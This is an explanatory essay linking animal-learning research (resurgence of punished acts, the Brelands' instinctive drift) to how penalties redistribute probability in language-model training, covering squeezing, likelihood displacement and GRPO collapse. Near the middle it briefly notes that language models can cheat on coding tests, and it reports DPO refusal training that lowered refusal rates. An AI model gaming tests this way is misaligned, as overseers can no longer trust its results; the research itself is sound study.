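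Fontes, Todorov and Shahan (2018) changed the last phase by punishing the replacement behavior while still rewarding it (*Punishment of an alternative behavior generates resurgence of a previously extinguished target*). Fontes's thesis, written under the name Azevedo, gives the fuller account.

In 1940 Mowrer taught rats to avoid shock by staying in a particular position, and then by pressing a pedal. When he electrified the pedal, they went back to the old position. In a 1996 experiment, Wilson and Hayes taught people one way of matching symbols and then another, and then showed the message "WRONG" when they used the second. Eighteen of the 23 participants went back to the first. But the rewards had stopped when the messages began, so either change could have caused the return.

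In the main experiment of 2018, six rats learned to press a lever for food. Then pressing stopped producing food, and the rats could earn it instead by poking their noses into a lit hole on the opposite wall. The different movement and location made it less likely that shocks for poking would also suppress pressing. Once pressing had become rare, each nose poke had a 50 percent chance of bringing a brief shock. The shock rose from 0.25 to 0.75 milliamperes over seven sessions, while pokes still earned food on the same schedule.

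All six rats began pressing the old lever again, though pressing it had not been rewarded since the first phase. In the first run, most did so only at shocks of 0.55 or 0.65 milliamperes. The experimenters then repeated the whole sequence twice, using five rats in the final run because an equipment problem had forced them to withdraw one. The old behavior returned every time, generally more strongly than before and at weaker shocks. Before each repeat, the rats had had both a break and experience of strong shock, and the 2022 comparison suggests that the strong shock mattered more.

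Azevedo argues that the shocks, not lost food, brought the old act back. Lost food is another possible cause because a rat that pokes less also earns less, and losing the replacement's food is enough to cause resurgence. Between the first repeat and the second, the loss of food at the weakest shock fell from 35 percent to 23 percent, yet some rats pressed the old lever more, which supports Azevedo's argument. But in the first run, the weakest shock reduced the rats' food by only about 7 percent, and most did not return to the lever until later, so lost food may well have contributed.

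Both explanations fit the broader idea that an old act returns when conditions for its replacement get worse. Fontes and colleagues favor a version based on the matching law, by which an animal divides its behavior among the available acts in proportion to their value. In its simplest form, the old act's share is

V(old) / (V(old) + V(new)),

where V is the value of each act, and the old act keeps some value because it once paid. If the old act is worth 1 and the replacement 9, the old act gets 10 percent of the animal's responses. If shocks cut the replacement's value to 3, its share rises to 25 percent, although the old act has not become any more rewarding.

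The formula predicts no responding for an act that has never been rewarded, since the act's value is zero. Yet in the last run all five rats pressed a second lever, which had never earned food, more than they had just before the shocks, though always fewer than three times a minute. Part of the increase on the old lever may therefore be general restlessness. But some rats pressed the old lever far more than three times a minute, so restlessness probably does not explain the whole increase.

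Shock can also disrupt a learned choice even when it does not punish that choice. In 1933 Hamilton and Krechevsky shocked rats before the animals chose a path in a maze, and 11 of 18 went back to the path they had learned first.

A sudden strong shock had a less consistent effect than a rising one. In another of Azevedo's experiments, the shock was 0.6 milliamperes from the start. Nose poking stopped almost completely, but only three of six rats returned to the old lever. The other three were still pressing it fairly often when the shocks began, then pressed it less. Azevedo suggests that the suppression may have spread from poking to pressing. The rats in this experiment had also learned to press under a different reward schedule, so the difference in results may not be due to the shock alone.

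Azevedo then replaced the shocks with pauses of 5 to 50 seconds in which the rats could earn nothing. Only one of six rats clearly returned to the old behavior. But the pauses never suppressed the replacement behavior, and some rats performed it more often. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a milder punishment causes resurgence.

Punishing the original act does not reliably prevent its return. Behaviorist Book Club describes experiments in which students earned points by pressing a button. The experimenters then rewarded a different button and, for some students, took away points for pressing the old one. Larger penalties almost eliminated the old response, but it came back when neither button earned points, regardless of how large the penalty had been. Strong shock may be an exception, as Azevedo cites a 2015 experiment in which it prevented the punished act from returning.

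The definition of resurgence now includes the idea that worsening conditions cause it, as in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues, 2025). That paper describes a way to reduce resurgence by mixing sessions in which the replacement behavior is rewarded with sessions in which it isn't. This gives the animal practice with an unrewarded replacement before the experimenter withdraws the reward permanently.

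## The Brelands' trained animals that drifted towards instinctive acts

Keller and Marian Breland saw trained animals drift towards acts that no trainer had set out to reward, whereas the rats in the resurgence experiments went back to an act that had once earned them food. The Brelands had been graduate students of Skinner, and in 1947 they founded Animal Behavior Enterprises, a business that trained animals with his methods. *More Misbehavior of Organisms* (Bihm, Gillaspy and Abbott, 2010) lists fairs, parks, businesses and the military among the company's customers.

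The Brelands' first report, in 1951, was wholly optimistic. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, and *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described the failures. Typically, an animal learned its routine and performed it well, then began to mix in acts that its species uses to find or prepare food. These acts grew more frequent even though they delayed the food or kept the animal from getting it. The Brelands called this instinctive drift.

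### Coins, capsules and a baseball

The Brelands tried to train a tame raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank for a display. It quickly learned to pick up a coin for food, but had trouble letting go when it had to drop the coin into a five-inch metal box. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent "seconds, even minutes" rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, even though it would have been fed as soon as it let go of both. The rubbing grew worse with time, and the Brelands gave up on the display. They recognized the movement as the "washing" that raccoons do with food, which may help to remove the shell of a crayfish.

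The pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for one reward. At first they ran back and forth quickly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig slowed down because it kept dropping the coin on the way, pushing it along the ground with its snout (rooting) and tossing it in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. The Brelands suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough to work, so they made them much hungrier, but the rooting grew stronger.

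Chickens drifted in three exhibits. In one, a chicken only had to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half of the birds began scratching at the platform, and they scratched more persistently when the wait was longer. About another quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots. The Brelands turned the scratching into a "dancing chicken" act, in which one bird might make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour working day. The scratching took effort but didn't lose the chicken any food, since the timer ran either way.

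In the second exhibit, a chicken pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule down a slide, then pecked the capsule off the end towards the customer. About 20 percent of the chickens failed. After a few successes, they started dragging capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, as a chicken might break a seed pod or kill an insect. Some birds dragged in more than half of their capsules, though they got no reward for these.

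The third exhibit was a miniature baseball game. A caged chicken pulled a loop that swung a bat, and received food if the ball reached the back fence. This worked until the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. The chickens then jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction, and the Brelands had to put the cage back. The chickens had never been able to reach the ball before, so they could not have learned to peck it for food.

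### What the observations can and cannot establish

The Brelands trained these animals with food and did not report punishing either the trained acts or the ones that intruded. Drift is therefore evidence about which acts intrude on training, but not about the effects of punishment. Dunham's gerbils changed their behavior because one act had begun to bring shocks, whereas the pigs changed theirs even though carrying coins still earned them as much food as before.

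The report also describes observations without controls. The Brelands wrote that they had picked their examples "more or less at random" from a great number of such failures. They didn't say how many pigs there were, and there was only one raccoon. They had no pigs that handled the same coins without earning food, so we can't tell how much pigs would root wooden coins anyway. The test with hungrier pigs is hard to interpret because the pigs were also getting more practice as they got hungrier, and there was no comparison group whose hunger stayed the same.

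Delayed reward may also have helped maintain some of the drift. A pig that rooted its coins for ten minutes still got food at the end, and food can strengthen acts that come well before it. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (López-Tolsa and Pellón, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats received a food pellet every 90 seconds but could cut the wait to 30 seconds by licking a water spout at least 30 times. They licked about four times as much as rats that received food at the same moments but had no control over it, even though most of the licking came long before the food. Something similar could have kept the pigs rooting and the raccoon rubbing. But delayed reward doesn't explain why those acts appeared, or why they became more common relative to quick delivery, which brought food sooner. It also doesn't account for the chickens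 that chased the baseball.

The Brelands called their examples "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory." They rejected three assumptions they thought psychologists had tacitly made: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species are insignificant, and that any response can be attached to any stimulus about equally easily. Uncontrolled observations are good enough to challenge these assumptions, because a few clear exceptions can refute a general rule. They are much less useful for estimating how often drift happens or finding out what causes it.

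### The token as a signal for food

Calling rooting an instinct does not explain why a pig would root at a wooden coin. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, proposed that the coin had become a signal for food. In Pavlov's experiments, dogs came to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that signals could trigger whole feeding movements in the same way, even when the trainer required a different behavior.

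Their own experiment supported this idea. They gave four hungry pigeons grain either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, whatever the birds did. Skinner had run a similar experiment in 1948 and concluded that food strengthens whatever a bird happens to be doing when it arrives, a result he called superstition. In the first few sessions, three of the four pigeons spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so they were usually doing this when the grain came. By Skinner's reasoning the habit should have grown stronger, but the birds abruptly dropped it and began pecking the wall around the feeder. One bird, which had not pecked in any earlier session, switched between its seventh and eighth. Once a bird began pecking just before food arrived, it never switched to another act.

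Pigeons eat grain by pecking, so here the signal (the time since the last feeding) produced the same movement as the food. The baseball chickens fit this pattern, since the moving ball came just before food and they pecked it. The dancing chickens do not, because they scratched the ground, which is how a chicken finds food, not how it eats. Staddon and Simmelhag therefore proposed more broadly that the best available signal for food puts the animal into a state that makes feeding acts more likely. Which act appears depends on what the surroundings suit, such as pecking at a ball or scratching on a bare platform.

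The account also explains why drift comes after learning. A coin can't signal food until the pig has learned to earn food with it, so successful training makes the drift possible. But the account doesn't explain why the pigs worked well for weeks after learning the task before they began to drift.

A further difficulty is that the Brelands began training with capsules that lay still, and pecking those earned food too, yet the chickens almost never grabbed a capsule until the capsules started rolling. Signaling food was evidently not enough to make the chickens grab them. A small moving object's resemblance to an insect could explain the grabbing, but only after the fact. Staddon and Simmelhag acknowledged that, without firmer principles, their scheme could appear to explain "everything—and nothing."

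Better evidence comes from a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams, which both Staddon and Simmelhag and later modelers relied on. If a small disc lights up for a few seconds before each delivery of food, pigeons start to peck it, although the food would come anyway. Williams and Williams arranged for a peck to turn off the light and cancel that delivery. The pigeons pecked less but did not stop, so they kept losing food. Staddon and Simmelhag saw this as a balance between two processes. Each peck loses the bird food, which weakens pecking. But whenever the bird holds back, food follows the light again, which restores its tendency to peck the light.

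### A reinforcement-learning model of the drift

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, turned this balance into a reinforcement-learning model. On each trial, a simulated pigeon either pecks, which earns 0, or holds back, which earns 1. An ordinary learner would soon hold back nearly every time. Dayan and colleagues added a built-in pull towards pecking that grows with the amount of food the bird expects. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much this pull counts against what the bird has learned about rewards. When learning has settled, the probability p of holding back satisfies

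p = σ(μ[(1 − ω) − ωp]),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and μ is how strongly the bird favors the better option. The probability appears on both sides because holding back earns food, and expecting food provokes pecking. With μ = 5, the value in their simulations, the formula gives these results.

| Weight of the built-in pull (ω) | Trials on which the bird holds back and is fed |
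|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

In the last row, the bird has learned that pecking earns nothing, yet it still pecks on 62 percent of trials. More training of the same kind would not reduce the pecking, because the bird has nothing left to learn about the rewards. Only a smaller ω would change the result. Dayan and colleagues chose the form of the pull, so the result establishes that such a pull would be enough to produce the behavior, but it does not establish whether pigeons work this way.

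Dayan and colleagues also offered a reason for the delay that Staddon and Simmelhag had left unexplained. Early in training, an animal may choose by working out what each act leads to, which makes the drawback of a useless act obvious. With practice, habit takes over, and the animal acts on stored preferences without considering outcomes. An innate pull can compete more directly with those preferences. On this view, the pigs began rooting when carrying coins became automatic. Dayan and colleagues suggested testing the idea by damaging the brain areas that support habits or planning, but they did not run the experiment.

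### Marian Breland Bailey's later reading

Many of Skinner's followers took the 1961 paper as a rejection of his science. Marian Breland Bailey thought they had misread it. In a 2001 interview published by Cattle Dog Publishing, she said the paper "didn't mean that we were abandoning operant conditioning," the training of behavior through its consequences. She and Keller had wanted psychologists to look at animals other than rats and pigeons. Skinner took the paper the wrong way at first, she said, "but we made up with him." She acknowledged that Keller was outspoken and had probably said things that people misunderstood.

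The 1961 paper gives some support to both readings. In it, the Brelands announced the failure of conditioning theory, but they also wrote that they did not mean to disparage conditioning techniques. Their response when training went wrong fits Marian Bailey's account better. They built an act around the scratching chickens and kept the baseball chickens in a cage, and their company trained more than 15,000 animals over 47 years. In *Misbehavior* (1993), she and her second husband, Robert Bailey, reported that the vast majority of behavior analysts had by then accepted instinctive behavior, though perhaps under another name.

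More recent work treats these dispositions as flexible. López-Tolsa and Pellón agree that the acts that appear around feeding depend on the species, the type of reward and the surroundings. But rats that normally drink soon after a food pellet will drink late in the interval between pellets if water is available only then. A disposition makes some acts more likely without fixing when they occur or whether they will replace a trained routine. Most of the Brelands' capsule chickens, for example, kept pecking the capsules off the slide as trained.

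Other learners may also drift, under continued training, towards acts they were already disposed to perform in that situation. A language model's dispositions would have to come from earlier training, which can also shape how it cheats on coding tests. To test this prediction fairly, an experimenter would need to identify the dispositions beforehand, as anyone who knew pigs could have done with rooting.

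## Where probability goes when one answer is pushed down

Dunham had to time everything a gerbil did to predict what it would do instead of eating. A language model's baseline is easier to get, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token before it produces one. If the options are linked only by the fact that their probabilities add up to one, a short calculation shows how penalizing one option changes the probabilities of all the others. Real networks depart from that calculation, sometimes so much that training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it refuse less often.

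### Logits and softmax

The model first gives each option a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so an option i with logit zᵢ has the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)].

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit changes none of them. An option can therefore become less likely even as its logit rises, if other logits rise more.

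Reinforcement learning pushes the logarithm of an answer's probability up or down, depending on the sign of the answer's advantage. For an answer y, that logarithm is

ln p_y = z_y − ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)].

It increases at a rate of 1 − p_y as y's own logit rises, and decreases at a rate of pᵢ as the logit of another option i rises. Training moves each logit in proportion to its rate, and a penalty reverses the direction. If β is the step size times the size of the penalty, one penalized sample changes the logits as follows:

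- The penalized option's logit falls by β(1 − p_y).
- Every other option's logit rises by β times that option's own probability.

The other options' logits rise even though nobody rewarded those options, because raising any of them enlarges the total in the denominator and so makes y less likely. Raising the logit of a likely option has more effect, since that option makes up more of the total. The effect doesn't depend on whether the option is a good answer.

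### An example with three options

Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. It answers B and receives a penalty, with β = 1. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e to the power of the change in its logit, then divided by 1.353, the sum of these products over all three answers.

| Option | Old probability | Change in logit | New weight | New probability |
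|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 1.093 | 0.81 |
| B (penalized) | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.111 | 0.08 |

C becomes less likely even though its logit rose and it received no penalty. B's probability falls by 0.19 and A's rises by 0.21, with the extra 0.02 coming from C. If A and C had split B's lost probability in proportion to their starting probabilities, as in Dunham's constant-share rule, A would have ended at 0.76 and C at 0.13.

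A second penalty of the same size on B would compound the effect, leaving A at 0.93, B at 0.02 and C at 0.05, which is less than half of C's original probability.

### Which alternatives gain

The update multiplies the weight of an unpenalized option i by exp(βpᵢ), and softmax then divides by the new total, Z. The option gains if its own factor is larger than Z, which means that

pᵢ > ln(Z)/β.

In the example, this threshold is 0.30, so A gains probability and C does not. A larger penalty raises the threshold towards the probability of the most likely alternative, until only that alternative gains.

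For a very small penalty the condition is simpler. The change in option i's probability is approximately

βpᵢ(pᵢ + p_y − S),

where S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. S is also the chance that two independent answers from the model would be the same. An alternative gains if its probability and the penalized option's add up to more than S. In the example S is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so an alternative to B needs a probability above 0.16. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), a paper on training one model to imitate another, gives a formula of the same form. It multiplies the advantage by the option's own probability and by a term that couples the option to the sampled one.

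S can never be larger than the largest single probability, so a small penalty on the most likely option raises the probability of every alternative. Alternatives can lose probability only when the penalty falls on a less likely option, as the same three options show with β still equal to 1.

| Penalized option | A (was 0.60) | B (was 0.30) | C (was 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
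| B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Penalizing C raises A by 0.11, which is more than C had to lose. About a third of A's gain comes from B.

*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that a stronger penalty on one token never spreads the remaining probability more evenly over the others, and that if the others started out equally likely, they stay that way. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) considers a model with several about equally likely answers and almost no chance of giving any other. When training penalizes one of these answers, its probability goes mostly to the rest of the group. So when a model has several good ways to answer, the probability taken from one can move harmlessly to the others.

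In reinforcement learning, a penalty applies only when the model produces the penalized answer. B comes up in 30 percent of samples, so on average the penalty moves the logits in the proportions given above but only 0.3 times as far. A penalty on a rare answer does the most damage to the other answers when it applies, but it seldom applies, and its average effect shrinks as the answer becomes rarer. Training on answers that someone else wrote lacks this limit, because it can push down an answer that the model would almost never give.

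### The squeezing effect

Pushing one output down moves probability mostly to outputs that were already likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that in a simplified setting, the penalized output always loses probability and the most likely alternative always gains it. Other outputs tend to lose probability, especially if the penalized output was already unlikely or a few outputs have most of the probability.

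They illustrated this with a simulated classifier with 50 options. When every option had a probability of about 0.02, penalizing one spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then made options 5 to 11 much more likely than the others. Penalizing option 11, the most likely, moved its probability to options 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. Penalizing option 42, whose probability was roughly one in 100,000, sharply raised option 11 and lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10.

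Their experiments on language models used direct preference optimization (DPO), which is preference training, not reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It uses no separate reward model and usually no new samples from the model. Other researchers had noticed that both responses often became less likely during DPO, which can happen because DPO only requires the gap between them to grow.

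Ren and Sutherland trained small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 pairs. None of the many kinds of response they tracked became more likely during DPO, including paraphrases, answers to other questions and scrambled words. The probability went to the tokens that the model already ranked first. In one model, the summed log-probability of the top-ranked token at each position rose from −113 before DPO to −63 after eight passes through the data. These tokens do not necessarily make a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration could explain why some models repeat phrases after such training.

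They tested the explanation with a counterintuitive remedy. Before DPO, they trained the model to imitate the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would later push down responses that were no longer unlikely. At first the model was slightly worse than an ordinarily trained one, winning about 47 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and Claude. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent according to ChatGPT and 60 percent according to Claude, and other responses lost probability more slowly. This supports the squeezing account, although the additional imitation training might have helped for other reasons.

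### Why a real network departs from the formula

The calculation assumes that each logit can change independently, but the options in a language model share parameters. The network converts the prompt and the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, called its unembedding. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training can change the hidden embedding, which shifts the logits of all the tokens at once.

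Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make a third, opposite answer more likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the hidden embedding is a single number, h, and the unembeddings are 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". The logits are then 2h, −2h and −3h. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" widens the gap between their logits, which is −2h − (−3h) = h, so training increases h. Each increase of 1 in h lowers the logit of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 2, but raises that of "Yes" by 2. The unembedding of "Never" has the same sign as that of "No" but is larger in size, so moving h away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

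Training adjusts the unembeddings too, which pushes "No" up. Whether "No" gains or loses overall depends on which effect is stronger.

### Models that learned to prefer "No" and said "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same thing in real models. When the preferred response becomes less likely during preference training, other responses necessarily become more likely. They call this likelihood displacement, and describe it as benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

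In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. They first trained three models to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected word. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Preferred word's probability before DPO | After its largest fall | Notable words that gained |
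|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The preferred word lost probability in every run. When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred word, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning gained as well. The drop occurred with one prompt and one-word answers, so it doesn't require a large dataset or long responses, which were two earlier explanations for it. A third was the imitation training that usually comes before DPO, but results were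 similar without it.

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs.

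Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal here, whereas safety training often has to balance it against helpfulness.

The likely reason is that the models already refused so often. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was pushing down one refusal to favor another, as with the pair "No" and "Never". The refusal rate also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause.

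### Scoring the similarity of two responses

If similar pairs cause displacement, removing them should prevent it. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the positions of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺,

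where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. H⁺·H⁻ estimates how much the push against the rejected response drags the preferred one down, and H⁺·H⁺ estimates how much the direct push lifts it. A high score therefore predicts displacement.

To check this, they ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. Evidently, two responses can be worded differently and still have similar embeddings.

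They then filtered the refusal data with a length-corrected version of the score, keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, and worked better than keeping all the data and adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs gave similar results, but with more than that, refusals fell again. This method discards at least 85 percent of the data. That may be acceptable for a goal as narrow as refusing, but the researchers did not test it on general instruction-following.

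### Whether squeezing can explain displacement

Ren and Sutherland had suggested that squeezing explains why preferred responses become less likely. Razin and colleagues object that it can't be the whole explanation, because preference training also pushes the preferred response up. When both responses are single words after the same prompt, the upward push lowers every other word's logit by exactly as much as the downward push raises it.

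The three options from earlier show the cancellation. Training the model to prefer C to B, with β equal to 1 for both pushes, raises C's logit by 1, lowers B's by 1 and leaves A's unchanged. C's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.28 and B's falls from 0.30 to 0.11, while A's barely changes, from 0.60 to 0.61. Razin and colleagues prove that with a fixed hidden embedding, the preferred word cannot lose probability in this setting. In their experiments, its probability fell by as much as 0.96, so changes in the embedding must have been responsible.

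In a later version of their paper, Ren and Sutherland accept that the upward and downward pushes cancel when both responses follow the same text. Once two longer responses diverge, however, the pushes act on different sets of probabilities. They argue that squeezing still dominates there, and they leave the interaction between the pushes to future work. Their argument seems reasonable for long responses, but it doesn't support squeezing as an explanation of the one-word experiments. The refusal experiments are also hard to explain by squeezing, because the rejected responses came from the model itself, and squeezing should be weakest for outputs the model is likely to produce.

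The embedding account describes the change at only one instant of training and makes the simplifying assumption that training can set each hidden embedding freely. It predicts which single words will gain probability, but Razin and colleagues could not characterize in general which longer responses would. They also don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common, since many developers have used DPO successfully.

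Later research on preference training has mostly tried to limit the downward push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the preferred ones. DPO automatically weakens its updates on such pairs, but often not enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* links squeezing to directions in which the training objective curves steeply and proposes a method to counter it. That paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, but the objection from Razin and colleagues is a good reason to distinguish them, because squeezing is only one possible cause of displacement.

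### Squeezing and displacement in reinforcement learning

A similar cancellation happens in GRPO at the start of an answer, where all the responses in a group share the same context and their advantages add up to zero. The pushes on any token that none of them used therefore cancel out. Likely tokens still gain on average when another token is penalized, because they appear in more of the group's responses and the penalty raises the advantage of each of those responses. Later in the answer, a penalized response has usually diverged from the others, so the formula for a single penalized sample applies directly.

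*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), which Ren co-wrote, found that penalizing wrong answers in GRPO can also leave correct answers barely more likely than before, or even less likely. The paper calls this lazy likelihood displacement. A wrong answer may contain many sound steps, and penalizing the whole answer makes those steps less likely too. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes a way to find the tokens in a wrong answer that training should not penalize. Leaving those tokens unpenalized improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models.

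The problem can be worse for models that use tools such as a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the probability of correct responses drifted before dropping sharply after about 120 training steps. The updates became very large, the reward declined and training collapsed. The paper attributes this to unfamiliar text returned by the tools and to correct and incorrect responses that begin the same way. Such responses resemble the similar pairs in the refusal experiments, although here the scores came from reinforcement learning.

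Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for squeezing at the level of single tokens. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, they tracked the probabilities of the highest-ranked tokens while GRPO trained two models on mathematics. The top-ranked token gained probability at the expense of plausible alternatives. Training only on penalized wrong answers slowed this shift but did not stop it. Rewards also contribute, because the top-ranked token appears most often in correct answers and so is reinforced most.

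Their remedy follows from the condition under which a token gains probability. Penalizing the top-ranked token flattens the distribution, while penalizing a lower-ranked one can sharpen it, so they apply a stronger penalty only when the penalized token ranks first. They also spread the reward for a correct token over several highly ranked ones. In a small simulated task, six sequences of choices earned a reward. GRPO ended up producing only one of them, while the modified method kept all six and made no errors. The modified method changed both the rewards and the penalties, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the penalties mattered.

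*SPS* (2026) extends the squeezing argument from tokens to whole responses, where penalizing an unlikely response concentrates probability on the most likely one. Sampling can make that concentration hard to reverse. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which a valid alternative becomes rare and the model stops producing it, so training cannot reward it. Later penalties do not bring it back, because the probability they release goes mainly to already dominant options.

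To estimate the harm such a collapse could do, Wang and colleagues gave a Qwen model the beginnings of correct solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems and compared its predictions with the next token in each solution. The model's top-ranked token matched in 83.84 percent of cases, and one of its top eight matched in 97.47 percent. Their conclusion that squeezing is bound to eliminate about 16 percent of valid reasoning paths goes too far, because a token that differs from the written solution may begin an equally good one, and training may never reach complete collapse. Still, the results show that correct continuations are often among the model's less likely options, the ones squeezing threatens.

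The formula also covers only one update, and the combined effect of thousands may differ. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that squeezing describes a single downward push well but may not be a stable endpoint for training. The probabilities change after every step, and rewards for other answers can redirect the probability that penalties free up.

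## Training a model on its wrong answers alone

Standard reinforcement learning rewards some answers and penalizes others in the same update, which makes it hard to tell what the penalties do. To separate the two, Zhu and colleagues had language models solve mathematics problems and used a program to check the final answers. They trained one copy of each model only by rewarding its right answers and another only by penalizing its wrong ones. The penalized copy became nearly as accurate as models trained in the standard ways, and it kept a wider range of correct solutions.

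Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model. The final version of the paper adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models trained on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and answered each problem eight times. Right answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1. To train on only the right or only the wrong answers, the researchers had to turn off the step that subtracts the average reward, because it would have reduced identical rewards to zero and the model would have learned nothing.

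### Scoring several attempts

The simplest score, pass@1, is the share of problems a model gets right in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, averaged over the problems. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each of them half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but the first model's pass@8 is still 50 percent, while the second's is 99.6 percent.

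To estimate pass@k for a problem, Zhu and colleagues sampled n answers, counted the c right ones and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of four answers is right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent.

Pass@k at a large k shows whether a model can still produce a right answer, even if only rarely. Training often raises pass@1 but pushes pass@k below that of the untrained model, a pattern that *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls pass@k inversion. However, pass@k also counts lucky guesses as solutions. Many of these papers test models on the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model given 256 attempts could guess some answers correctly.

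### Rewards alone and penalties alone

The table gives pass@1 and pass@256, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three tests. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an older standard method that uses a second network to estimate advantages.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
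| Rewards alone | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Penalties alone | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| Penalties, with rewards at one tenth weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

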